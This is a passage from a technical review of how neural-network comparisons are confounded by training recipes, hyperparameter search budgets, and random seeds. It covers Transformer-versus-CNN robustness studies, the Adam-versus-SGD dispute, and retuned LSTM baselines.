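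Part of the difficulty with width was due to chance. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded pairs of runs whose generalisation gaps were too close to rank reliably, which with 10,000 test images meant less than about 2 points apart. Only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of width remained. Jiang and colleagues did not discard such pairs, so some of the failures in their width column may reflect noise in the gaps.

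Judging a measure by its worst case is severe, because a measure that fails in one unusual setting scores the same as one that fails in every setting. Dziugaite and colleagues also reported averages and 90th percentiles, and examined where failures occurred. On the house-number images alone, the path norm correctly predicted the effect of every change in depth. Another measure, which combines the size of the weights with their sensitivity to random changes, had noticeable errors on depth for only ten pairs of settings. All ten involved very wide networks with low learning rates and the smallest training set. This pattern is an interaction, and theorists can use it to identify networks that the theory does not yet cover.

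Later researchers adopted Jiang and colleagues' two controls, conditional mutual information and the granulated coefficient, more readily than the worst-case standard. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a contest to predict generalisation that used conditional mutual information for scoring. *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applied both controls to a measure of how well a network tolerates losing weights. *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023) used the granulated coefficient across learning rates and batch sizes, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) used it for measures based on how confidently a network separates classes. Both controls average over settings, so a measure can score well on both and still fail for particular networks.

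The same precaution is useful outside the study of generalisation. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* compares several measures of how regular training is, using five architectures and six training configurations. It calculates correlations separately within each of the 30 combinations and reports the median, because pooling the configurations could itself create correlations.

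### Robustness of Transformers and convolutional networks

Around 2021, several studies reported that Vision Transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to images unlike those in the training set, and suggested that attention was the reason. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) noted that these studies often compared a Transformer that had 86 million weights to a ResNet-50 that had 25 million, and that the training data, number of epochs and augmentation also differed.

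One study compared ResNet-50 with the similarly sized DeiT-S. Both trained for 100 epochs and reached almost equal ImageNet accuracy, at 76.9% and 76.8%. The study tested them on images that an adversary had altered to cause mistakes, and on images with natural or artificial changes.

One attack pastes small textured patches onto the image. Under this attack, the Transformer DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. But DeiT-S was trained with augmentation that mixes or covers parts of images, and ResNet-50 was not. When ResNet-50 was trained with the same three augmentations, it reached 48.6%, and with the best combination of them it reached 52.4%. Augmentation was a confound, and matching it removed the Transformer's advantage.

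A second attack changes every pixel slightly. Both networks were trained on attacked images to defend against it, and DeiT-S again did better than ResNet-50, with 40.3% accuracy against 32.3%. Copying the Transformer's training recipe did not help this time, because AdamW made ResNet-50's training collapse and strong augmentation made it unstable. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLU activation with the Transformer's GELU raised its accuracy to 40.3%, the same as DeiT-S.

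Bai and colleagues describe this as adopting the Transformer's training recipe, but an activation function is part of the architecture. The experiment therefore shows that a small architectural change other than attention can explain the difference. When they trained DeiT-S with ResNet-50's recipe, its accuracy under attack fell to 31.9%, about the same as the original ResNet-50's. Comparing the two networks under that recipe would have shown almost no difference between them.

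More of the Transformer's advantage remained on unusual images. ImageNet-A contains difficult natural photographs, ImageNet-C applies corruptions such as blur and noise, and Stylized-ImageNet replaces the textures of objects. The ImageNet-C column gives an error score, so lower is better.

| Network and recipe | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C error | Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, customary recipe | 76.9% | 3.2% | 57.9 | 8.3% |
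| ResNet-50, DeiT-S recipe | 76.3% | 4.5% | 55.6 | 8.2% |
| ResNet-50, best recipe found | 75.7% | 6.3% | 52.3 | 10.8% |
| DeiT-S, its own recipe | 76.8% | 12.2% | 48.0 | 13.0% |

DeiT-S stayed ahead in all three comparisons. Bai and colleagues' conclusion that differences in recipe were not the key to the gap is too strong, because the best recipe removed about a third of the gap on ImageNet-A and more than half on the other two tests. They found this recipe by testing the learning-rate schedule, then the optimiser, then the augmentation. They did not search over learning rates or weight decay, so a fuller search might have removed more of the gap.

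Matching accuracy also meant comparing networks of different sizes. In 300-epoch runs, DeiT-S was 1.8 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images and 10.4 points more accurate on ImageNet-A. Bai and colleagues considered this comparison unfair, so they compared DeiT-S with ResNet-101, which had similar ordinary accuracy but twice as many weights. The lead on ImageNet-A shrank to 1.6 points, though DeiT-S remained 3.0 points better on ImageNet-C and 3.2 on Stylized-ImageNet. Most of the apparent robustness on ImageNet-A was therefore associated with higher accuracy in general.

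### Which part of the architecture matters

Bai and colleagues credited the remaining advantage to attention, partly because a hybrid of a ResNet and a Transformer was more robust than a pure ResNet. But the two families differ in many other ways. In a follow-up paper, *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained every network with the 300-epoch DeiT recipe and gave convolutional networks features of Transformers other than attention.

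A convolutional network beat DeiT-S on all four robustness tests, using a similar amount of computation, after three changes: cutting the image into separate patches at the input, using larger filters, and removing some activation and normalisation layers. Its lead was 2.4 points on Stylized-ImageNet and 3.9 on a set of sketches. The input change alone raised one network's accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet from 10.6% to 17.0%, though its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79.7% to 78.5%.

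Training both networks with the same recipe does not ensure a neutral comparison, as the earlier results for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S showed. Here the recipe came from work on DeiT, so any bias probably favoured the Transformer. The convolutional network's win is therefore good evidence that attention is not necessary for this level of robustness. The size of the win is less certain, because Wang and colleagues chose their design changes using the same robustness tests.

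Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, rejected using a shared training recipe. They argued that Bai and colleagues had weakened DeiT-S by cutting its training from the usual 300 epochs to 100 and removing some augmentation. They instead used published networks trained with the standard settings for each, most of which were pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. This table compares four of them. BiT is a ResNet variant, ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows several Transformer features, and Swin is a Transformer whose attention works within local windows.

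| Network | Weights (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R101x1 | 44 | 75.9% | 16.3% | 41.7% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 85.5% | 52.6% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 78.0% | 24.2% | 43.2% |
| Swin-B | 87 | 84.7% | 49.7% | 59.6% |

The two Transformers differ by 25 points on ImageNet-A, while Swin-B and the convolutional ConvNeXt-B differ by 3. The division into Transformers and convolutional networks therefore explains little here. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner in their other tests either, including tests of how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

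Because this comparison uses each network's customary settings, it can't show why one network is more robust than another. Even how test images are preprocessed affects the results. When Pinto and colleagues used a different preprocessing pipeline in an appendix, BiT-R101x1's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 82.0% on ImageNet and from 16.3% to 38.3% on ImageNet-A. The 22-point gain on ImageNet-A is larger than many of the gaps between networks.

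Newer studies mostly still find an advantage for Transformers over ResNets. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, all trained by OpenAI on the same data. The Transformer versions were substantially more accurate and more robust. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) also finds CLIP Transformers generally more robust than CLIP ResNets of similar size. Using the same training data removes one important confound, but the hyperparameters may not have been equally suitable for each network.

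Transformers' advantage is less consistent over other convolutional networks and on other tests. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) reports that Transformers generally do better, but that the convolutional EfficientNet can be comparable. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested how well networks recognise objects from fragments of their outlines. Among networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, convolutional networks averaged 32.5% and Transformers 31.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence supports a robustness advantage for Transformers over ordinary ResNets, which changes to the training recipe have reduced but not removed, but it does not support a general advantage for attention.

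### Equal error with different learned functions

Bai and colleagues matched accuracy to study other differences between networks. Two networks with the same error can still make quite different predictions. If the correct answer is 0, networks that predict 1 and −1 have the same squared error, although their predictions are 2 apart. When two networks differ in optimiser as well as architecture, the optimiser may cause such a difference.

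Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026), in *Same Error, Different Function*, measured how large the optimiser's effect can be. They trained four architectures (an MLP, a convolutional network, an LSTM and a Transformer) with each of three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon) to forecast the next day's volatility, or size of price movements, for S&P 500 stocks. For each of the 12 combinations, they tuned the learning rate and weight decay, then trained 13 networks with different seeds and tested them on 564,795 observations.

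The average errors ranged only from 0.575 to 0.591, and 59 of the 66 pairs of combinations showed no statistically significant difference. Because noisy data can hide a real difference, Cortesi and colleagues also tested whether the errors were equal within a stated tolerance. Ten of the 66 pairs passed at a tolerance of 0.003, 31 at 0.005 and 45 at 0.01. Whether two models "perform the same" therefore depends on the tolerance.

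To compare the functions themselves, they calculated the typical distance between two networks' predictions for the same observations. Changing the seed also changes the predictions, so they divided the distance between optimisers by the average distance between repeated runs of the same optimiser. For the MLP, repeated Adam runs differed by 0.0400 and repeated Muon runs by 0.0119, an average of 0.02595. An Adam run and a Muon run differed by 0.0539, so the ratio is about 2.1. Dividing by only the larger repeat distance gives a more cautious 1.35.

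| Architecture | Adam–Muon distance relative to the average repeat distance | Relative to the larger repeat distance |
|---|---|---|
| MLP | 2.08 | 1.35 |
| Convolutional network | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| LSTM | 1.39 | 1.33 |
| Transformer | 1.13 | 1.08 |

For the Transformer, the more cautious ratio was statistically indistinguishable from 1, so the optimiser's effect on the learned function depends on the architecture.

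In a more tightly controlled experiment, networks trained with different optimisers started from identical weights and received the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, their predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times as far apart as those of repeated runs with either optimiser. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but their errors differed in size by less than 0.7% of it. Because Cortesi and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately, these differences include the effects of different learning rates and weight decay.

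The differences can matter in practice. When Cortesi and colleagues used the forecasts to sort stocks into portfolios by expected volatility, two MLPs had almost the same return relative to risk before trading costs. But one replaced 16.3% of its portfolio each day and the other 10.5%, so the first required about 55% more trading. These portfolios included data from the training period, so they illustrate the difference in behaviour but do not estimate future profits.

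Cortesi and colleagues also found that the sharpness of the loss, measured as its greatest curvature, changed with the learning rate. When they cut an MLP's learning rate to a tenth and continued training with SGD, sharpness rose from about 29 to 85. In a control run at the old rate, it stayed near its earlier level. Two networks trained at different rates could therefore differ in sharpness for reasons unrelated to their architectures.

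Matching networks on accuracy does not ensure that they have learned the same things. Suppose a Transformer trained with AdamW and a convolutional network trained with SGD are equally accurate but rely on different image features. The difference could come from the architecture, the optimiser or both. Training each architecture with each optimiser is the direct way to separate their effects. Bai and colleagues did part of this by switching ResNet-50's optimiser from SGD to AdamW. The switch worsened its ImageNet-C score by 2.4 points, compared with the 4.3-point gap between the best ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, but barely changed its ImageNet-A score.

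Studies also need a baseline for how much repeated runs disagree, because even networks of the same design give different predictions on some inputs. Optimisers may influence the learned function more in predicting stock volatility than in tasks with a clearer signal, because volatility is noisy and many different functions fit it about equally well. Researchers can test this by saving each network's individual predictions and comparing them across seeds, optimisers and architectures.

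## How much tuning each network gets, and how chance enters

Training each architecture with each optimiser separates their effects only if researchers find settings that suit every combination. A short search can miss the settings that one of the networks needs. A longer search is more likely to find them, but it is also more likely to produce a run that scores well by chance. Either problem can change which network scores higher.

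### Search space and tuning budget

A search space is the set of hyperparameter values a search may try, and the tuning budget is the number of trials (training runs) it may use. In a grid search, the researcher lists values for each setting and tries every combination. In a random search, a program draws each value from a range. It usually draws learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.001 to 0.01 gets as many trials, on average, as the range from 0.01 to 0.1.

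Suppose network A scores 80 with every setting in its search space, while network B scores 85 with one setting in ten and 70 with the rest. After $n$ random trials, the chance that none used a good setting for B is $0.9^n$, so B's expected best score is $85 - 15 \times 0.9^n$. That is 76.1 after five trials and 83.2 after twenty. B's expected best score stays below A's for the first ten trials and exceeds it from the eleventh onwards.

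The search space matters as much. If a researcher narrows B's ranges so that one setting in five is good, B overtakes A at the fifth trial. If the ranges leave out the good settings, B stays at 70 however long the search runs.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best validation score for every budget, as a curve. They can calculate it from a single random search. If $F(v)$ is the share of trials that scored $v$ or less, the chance that $n$ trials all score $v$ or less is $F(v)^n$, so

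$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\big(F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\big),$$

where $F(v^-)$ is the share that scored strictly less than $v$.

They ran 50 random trials each for a convolutional network and for logistic regression, a much simpler linear model, on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets up to about ten trials, and the convolutional network for larger ones. They also compared ways of giving a text classifier pretrained representations of words. Simple word vectors did best with less than two hours of computation, and a pretrained language model with frozen weights did best with between about six hours and a day. With ten days, training the language model's weights as well gave better results.

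Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula slightly understates the expected best because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice. With three trials that scored 70, 72 and 77, it gives 74.6 for a budget of two, but the average best over the three possible pairs of different trials is 75.3. The error is largest when the budget is close to the number of trials run.

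### The dispute over adaptive optimisers

The outcome of a dispute about optimisers in the late 2010s depended on the choice of search space. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale the step for each weight by the size of its recent gradients. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) argued that these optimisers find solutions that generalise worse than those SGD finds.

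As part of their case, Wilson and colleagues constructed a problem in which each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1. The first input equals the label, the next two always equal 1, and the rest are unique to that example, so they don't help classify any other. They proved that adaptive methods starting from zero give every weight the same size, $\tau$. For a new example only the first three inputs matter, so the network computes $\tau(y + 2)$, which is $3\tau$ for one class and $\tau$ for the other. Both are positive, so the network puts every new example in the same class. SGD finds the solution with the smallest weights, which classifies new examples correctly as long as the classes are not too unbalanced.

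They also trained networks on four real tasks, with five random starting points each. They tried at least five learning rates for each optimiser, extended the grid whenever the best value lay at its edge, and tuned how the learning rate fell during training. They left all other settings at their defaults. On CIFAR-10, SGD reached a test error of 7.65%, while RMSProp, a close relative of Adam and the best of the adaptive methods, reached 9.60%. The gaps on the other tasks were smaller. On one sentence-parsing task, SGD scored 91.24 and Adam 91.11.

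Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, objected to the defaults, above all to Adam's $\epsilon$, the small constant that prevents division by zero. Most researchers leave it at $10^{-8}$. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than the gradients, however, it dominates the denominator:

$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\hat s} + \epsilon} \approx \frac{\eta}{\epsilon}.$$

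When $\epsilon$ is much larger than the gradients, every weight gets nearly the same multiplier, and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. For two weights with steady gradients of 1 and 0.01, Adam with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ moves both by about $\eta$ per step. With $\epsilon = 1{,}000$ and $\eta = 100$, it moves them by about 0.1 and 0.001, as SGD would with a learning rate of 0.1.

From this Choi and colleagues developed an inclusion relation. An update rule $M$ is a special case of a rule $N$, written $M \subseteq N$, if for any settings of $M$, $N$ has settings that bring its steps as close as desired to those of $M$, whatever gradients the run has produced so far. SGD is a special case of SGD with momentum, because setting the momentum to zero recovers it. SGD with momentum is in turn a special case of Adam. With enough tuning, the more general optimiser can never do worse.

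The relation does not determine how much tuning is enough, so they tested this experimentally. They used Wilson and colleagues' code to train the same kind of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and widened the hyperparameter search in stages.

| Settings tuned | Test errors of SGD, momentum, RMSProp and Adam |
|---|---|
| Initial learning rate only, as in the original study | RMSProp and Adam worse |
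| Initial learning rate, momentum and $\epsilon$ | Nearly identical |
| Learning-rate schedule, in Choi and colleagues' own code | Equal within error bars |
| Schedule, weight decay and all optimiser settings, own code | Lower for all four, still no difference |

The second row is weaker evidence for Adam than it looks. The final search space for Adam's $\epsilon$ ran from $10^6$ to $10^{10}$, where Adam is effectively SGD with momentum. The result shows that a fully tuned Adam need not lose, but Wilson and colleagues could still be right that adaptive scaling hurts performance on this task. The third row is better evidence against their claim, because $\epsilon$ stayed at its original value and a better learning-rate schedule alone closed the gap.

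Choi and colleagues found the same pattern on two tasks from *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite for optimisers. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam did worse than momentum on a convolutional network, and plain SGD was slightly ahead on a language model of *War and Peace*. When they tuned every optimiser setting, Adam came first, momentum second and SGD last on both tasks. Even after full tuning, though, a Transformer trained on a larger language task needed only 60% as many steps with Adam as with momentum to reach the same error.

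Choi and colleagues reject giving every optimiser the same search space, because settings with the same name can have different units. The learning rate, for example, multiplies the gradient itself in SGD and a rescaled gradient in Adam. Wilson and colleagues' best learning rates on CIFAR-10 were 0.5 for SGD and 0.0003 for Adam, so a shared range from 0.01 to 1 would have given Adam only learning rates that were far too high. They avoided this problem by using separate learning-rate grids, but they tuned the same list of settings for every optimiser, and that list left out the one that mattered to Adam.

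Choi and colleagues ran a broad first search for each optimiser, used the results to choose a narrower final range, and checked that the best values were not near its edges. The choice of range also matters when comparing architectures, because the same learning rate can affect two networks differently.

The inclusion argument applies only partly to architectures. If the search for a new network can switch off its new component, and so recover the old network, the tuned new network can do worse than the old one only through too little search or bad luck. A wide network also contains a narrow one, because its extra weights could be zero. But those weights are set by training, not by the search, so the wide network isn't guaranteed to do as well.

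### Counting the cost of tuning

Few researchers can tune every setting for every network, and a practitioner who can run only ten trials gains little from knowing how well Adam could perform after a thousand. Prabhu Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argued that a comparison should account for the resources used in the search. They said Choi and colleagues had in effect assumed an unlimited tuning budget by comparing only the best performance each optimiser could reach. They also objected that Choi and colleagues had chosen the search spaces by hand for each dataset, which is unrealistic for an automatic search on a new problem.

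They define an optimiser as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its hyperparameters. The distribution is the same for every task and describes where a user with no special knowledge should look. They then measure the expected best score at each tuning budget, as Dodge and colleagues do. At small budgets, this measure favours an optimiser that scores fairly well across almost all of its search space over one that scores very well only in a tiny region.

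On nine tasks, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every tuning budget tested. The SGD variants started about 20% behind it, and the gap narrowed to about 10% as the budget grew. Tuning all of Adam's settings did worse at first but ended within 2–3% of tuning only the learning rate. On the classification tasks, tuning extra settings lowered the average result until the budget reached about 16 trials.

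Prabhu Teja S and colleagues describe their protocol as almost free of human bias, but they fitted its distributions on mostly the same tasks they later used to compare the optimisers. They ran a broad random search on the *DeepOBS* tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted the distributions to those. They did not count this search towards the budget. Their range for $\epsilon$ also stopped at 1, far below the values at which Choi and colleagues' Adam matched momentum on CIFAR-10. The two studies therefore tested different versions of Adam as well as different budgets.

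The disagreement is smaller than it appears. Choi and colleagues noted afterwards that fewer than 20 trials would have given similar results in many cases, but only inside search spaces that earlier trials had already narrowed. Much of the work of tuning is finding which ranges to search, and researchers have already done that work for convolutional networks over years of training them. They lack that knowledge for a new architecture, so giving each network ten trials is less equal than it sounds.

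Researchers with limited resources can also try several optimisers at their default settings instead of tuning one. *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, a benchmark of 15 optimisers with more than 50,000 runs, found that the two approaches worked about equally well and that no optimiser dominated across the tasks tested.

### Rankings that change with the budget

Three large studies from 2026 measured how rankings change with the tuning budget. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on two small language models and two Vision Transformers. Each optimiser got 23 candidate settings per task. They chose the best candidate using one seed, retrained it with five new seeds, and looked at the test data only after finalising every choice.

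When both optimisers had seen the same amount of data, Muon did better on all four tasks, with lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, Muon still did better on the vision tasks, but AdamW did better on the language tasks, partly because Muon's slower update steps took up more than half of its training time in the implementation tested.

They then asked what would have happened with fewer candidates. Regret here is how much worse the best candidate in the smaller set is than the best of all 23 for the same optimiser.

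| Candidates available | Expected regret, Muon | Expected regret, AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.66% | 7.52% |
| 5 | 1.69% | 0.42% |
| 10 | 0.67% | 0.09% |

Regret is measured against each optimizer's own best result, and Muon's best is better than AdamW's, so Muon's higher regret does not by itself make it the worse choice for someone who can't tune. Muon's lead at equal data was 3–4% on the language tasks and 17–22% on the vision tasks. If the regret were the same on every task, AdamW would lead on language and Muon on vision with one random candidate each, and Muon would lead on all four tasks with five each. Akhtar and colleagues add that equal numbers of candidates do not mean equal coverage of the two search spaces.

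The AlgoPerf benchmark measures how quickly a training algorithm brings a fixed network to a target score. Its organisers ran 100 hyperparameter settings for each of four optimisers on nine tasks, from image classification to translation (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*). They scored each run by dividing the time allowed by the time it took to reach the target, extrapolating some of the times. NAdamW is AdamW with a modified form of momentum, DiLoCo alternates ordinary AdamW steps with occasional larger ones, and AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients.

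| Optimiser | Settings tuned | Best setting for each task | Best single setting for all tasks | Share kept | Settings with an average score of 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 5 | 1.973 | 0.927 | 47.0% | 71% |
| NAdamW | 3 | 1.509 | 0.989 | 65.5% | 70% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 1.403 | 0.583 | 41.5% | 85% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1.279 | 0.786 | 61.4% | 1% |

In the same runs, the best optimizer depends on how a team tunes. Muon is best for a team that can tune for each task, NAdamW for a team that wants one setting for every task, and DiLoCo for a team that can run at most five trials.

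On the AlgoPerf leaderboard, where each entry had to use the same hyperparameters for all tasks, an entry labelled AdEMAMix came second of 13 but was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. Its settings phased in AdEMAMix's slow average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted only 8,000 to 113,000 steps, so the slow average hardly contributed. A version that did use the slow average came twelfth.

The largest study covers offline policy learning, in which a program learns how to act, such as how to move a robot arm, from a fixed set of recordings. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using up to 200 trials for most combinations of algorithm and dataset. On 49 datasets where they could also run the original authors' code with the recommended settings, tuning reversed the ranking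 of two well-known algorithms, BCQ and IQL.

In tasks with continuous actions, such as robot control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the algorithms took longer to settle into the ranking that the full search gave. On Atari games, which have a small set of possible actions, the ranking became fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores were still rising. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. For continuous control, that budget is better suited to finding a good policy than to deciding which algorithm is best, because the ranking can still change after the scores level off.

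### The best of many runs is partly lucky

Selection bias is the amount by which a winning score overstates the winner's true quality because the researcher picked it for being high. Suppose a network performs equally well with every setting in a search, so that its scores differ only by chance. The best score will still be above the average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected excess of the best of $n$ trials, in standard deviations, is

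$$c_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ the share of results below $z$.

| Trials | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected excess of the best (standard deviations) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

If a new network gets 20 trials and an equally good baseline gets 5, and no setting is better than any other, the new network will appear to lead by 1.87 − 1.16 = 0.71 standard deviations on average, only because it got more trials. The standard deviations between repeated runs cited earlier ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points, so the false lead would be between 0.09 and 0.49 points.

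Equal budgets remove the bias only if both networks' scores are equally noisy. If one network's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points and the other's 0.6, the best of 20 trials overstates the first network's average score by 0.37 points and the second's by 1.12. The noisier network then appears 0.75 points better even when the two have the same average score.

In a real search some settings are truly better than others, so the winner is usually both good and lucky. Suppose the settings' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.3 points and chance adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.4. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the best of 20 is about 0.94 points above the average. If both distributions are normal, chance accounts for the same share of that lead as of the variance, $0.16/0.25$, or 64%. If the researcher trained the winner again, its lead would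 shrink on average by about 0.6 points, to 0.34.

Chance probably matters more late in a search. Omi and colleagues compared how much hyperparameters and random seeds affected the score for 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset. Across the whole search, hyperparameters had the larger effect in 92% of the pairs. Among the best quarter of the settings, the two effects were about the same size. The choice between the last few candidates therefore depends largely on luck. This may be why a weight decay that looked best on three seeds in the grokking experiments lost its advantage on five.

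Researchers can tune seeds too, even unintentionally. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports 2,100 runs that adapted the language model BERT to four tasks with fixed hyperparameters, varying only the seeds for the starting weights of the final layer and for the order of the data. The two seeds had effects of similar size, and some starting weights did well on several tasks. Reporting the best of 20 seeds biases the result in the same way as reporting the best of 20 equally good learning rates.

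### Fresh seeds and fresh data

The remedy for selection bias is to retrain the winner with seeds that were not used to choose it. Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, did this for ten image-classification architectures, including ResNets of different depths, on six datasets. They gave each architecture the same search budget on each dataset, chose its settings on validation data, retrained it with ten seeds, and compared the test errors. They also ran a comparison in which every network used the ResNet designers' published hyperparameters.

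The ranking of the architectures changed greatly from one seed to the next on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but was more stable on CIFAR-100. A single run per network would often have given a ranking that a second run would not have reproduced, especially on the easier datasets, where the networks' scores were close.

Tuning mattered less here than it did in the dispute over Adam. The score distributions overlapped about as much in the same-settings comparison as in the tuned one, and the improved ResNets did not score highest under their own designers' settings. All ten networks were convolutional, which may be why the same settings worked fairly well for all of them. Choi and colleagues suspected that comparisons of optimisers depend more on tuning than comparisons of architectures do.

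Training with new seeds still leaves the data unchanged. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured each source of chance separately on five tasks. The team fixed the hyperparameters and ran 200 trainings for each source, varying only that source. The split of examples into training and test data caused the most variance, and the starting weights usually caused less than half as much. The team then repeated the whole hyperparameter search 20 times for each of three search methods. Chance in the search caused about as much variance as the starting weights. Together, these effects were about as large as typical published improvements.

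Most of the variation in a network's score due to the choice of test images follows from a formula. If a network classifies a share $p$ of all possible images correctly, its score on $n$ random images has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For 91% accuracy on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that is 0.29 percentage points. For 80% on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, it is 0.18 points, which is more than the 0.10 points between seeds in the ResNet-50 study. Two networks tested on the same images tend to fail on the same difficult ones, so the gap between their scores is less noisy than if each were tested on a separate sample.

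Averaging repeated runs reduces only the chance effects that differ between them. Suppose a single hyperparameter search contributes a standard deviation of 0.2 points and everything else contributes 0.3. One run then has a standard deviation of 0.36. Averaging ten runs that share the search brings it to 0.22, and more runs can't bring it below 0.2. Ten runs with ten separate searches would bring it to 0.11, but would need ten times as much computation for the searches. Bouthillier and colleagues found that running the search once and varying everything else, including the data split, gets closer to the result of a separate search for every run than varying only the starting weights does, and uses 1/51 of the computation that separate searches would need.

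A winner may also suit the validation examples used to select it. Retraining with new seeds removes the luck of the run but not this fit, which only unused test data can expose. Dodge and colleagues want researchers to report validation results alongside test results, because validation results show how much the outcome depended on the search. None of the 50 language-processing papers they picked at random from a 2018 conference reported everything on their list of recommended details.

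Wilson and colleagues had chosen their CIFAR-10 settings by training loss, since the dataset has no official validation set. Choi and colleagues checked whether this unusual choice explained Adam's poor performance. They selected on validation data instead, and the result did not change.

Bolatov, Shulgin and colleagues (2026) followed most of these practices in *Optimizers for Diffusion Models*. They compared seven optimisers on four tasks for diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise. Each optimiser got 50 or 100 short trials per task. They generally widened a grid when the best value lay on its edge, though ten of the chosen values still lay on an edge. They then retrained each optimiser's best settings for the full length with three seeds and compared the optimisers within each seed.

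Comparing optimisers on the same seeds can reveal very small differences. On a task with small molecules, Muon reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 2.069 and AdamW 2.072, while each varied by about 0.014 between seeds. The gap was visible because a seed that was bad for one optimiser was bad for all. But Bolatov and colleagues used only three seeds, and counted a difference as real if it exceeded twice its standard error. With three pairs, two equally good optimisers would appear to differ by that test about 18% of the time. If all the optimisers were equal, chance alone would produce about four such differences across the 24 comparisons with AdamW. Muon's lead on a news-text task, 61.6 against 68.2 with standard deviations below 1, is much less likely to be due to chance than its lead on molecules.

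A real difference can also be too small to matter to someone who will train a network only once. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how likely one run of the new method is to beat one run of the old. If both methods have the same spread and their averages differ by one standard deviation, the better method would win 76% of the time.

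## Architecture claims re-tested with tuned baselines

Researchers test whether a newer network's published advantage came from unequal tuning by tuning the older network as thoroughly and comparing the two again. Some well-known advantages shrank or disappeared in these re-tests, and others survived.

### Recurrent language models

A recurrent network reads a text one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes. The LSTM, introduced in 1997, was for years the standard recurrent network for language. By 2017, papers had reported lower perplexity for two newer designs on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text. The Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) updates its memory in several steps for each word, and an automated search over thousands of candidates produced NAS.

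Melis and colleagues gave all three designs the same number of weights, which is 24 million for the tuned networks in the table. An automatic tuner chose the learning rate, weight decay, several dropout rates and the share of weights used for word embeddings, running about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The table gives test perplexities, where lower is better. WikiText-2 is a set of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of the Penn Treebank.

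| Network | Best earlier score, Penn Treebank | Tuned, Penn Treebank | Tuned, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 62.4 (54 million) | 59.7 | 69.8 |

On the Penn Treebank, the LSTM improved by 10.7 points, the RHN by 3.2 and NAS by 2.7, which moved the LSTM, the oldest design, from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was too large to be chance, and the LSTM's lead over the RHN is several times that on both datasets. Its lead over NAS on the Penn Treebank is less secure, because Melis and colleagues tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one, and the one-layer networks effectively tied at 59.5 and 59.7.

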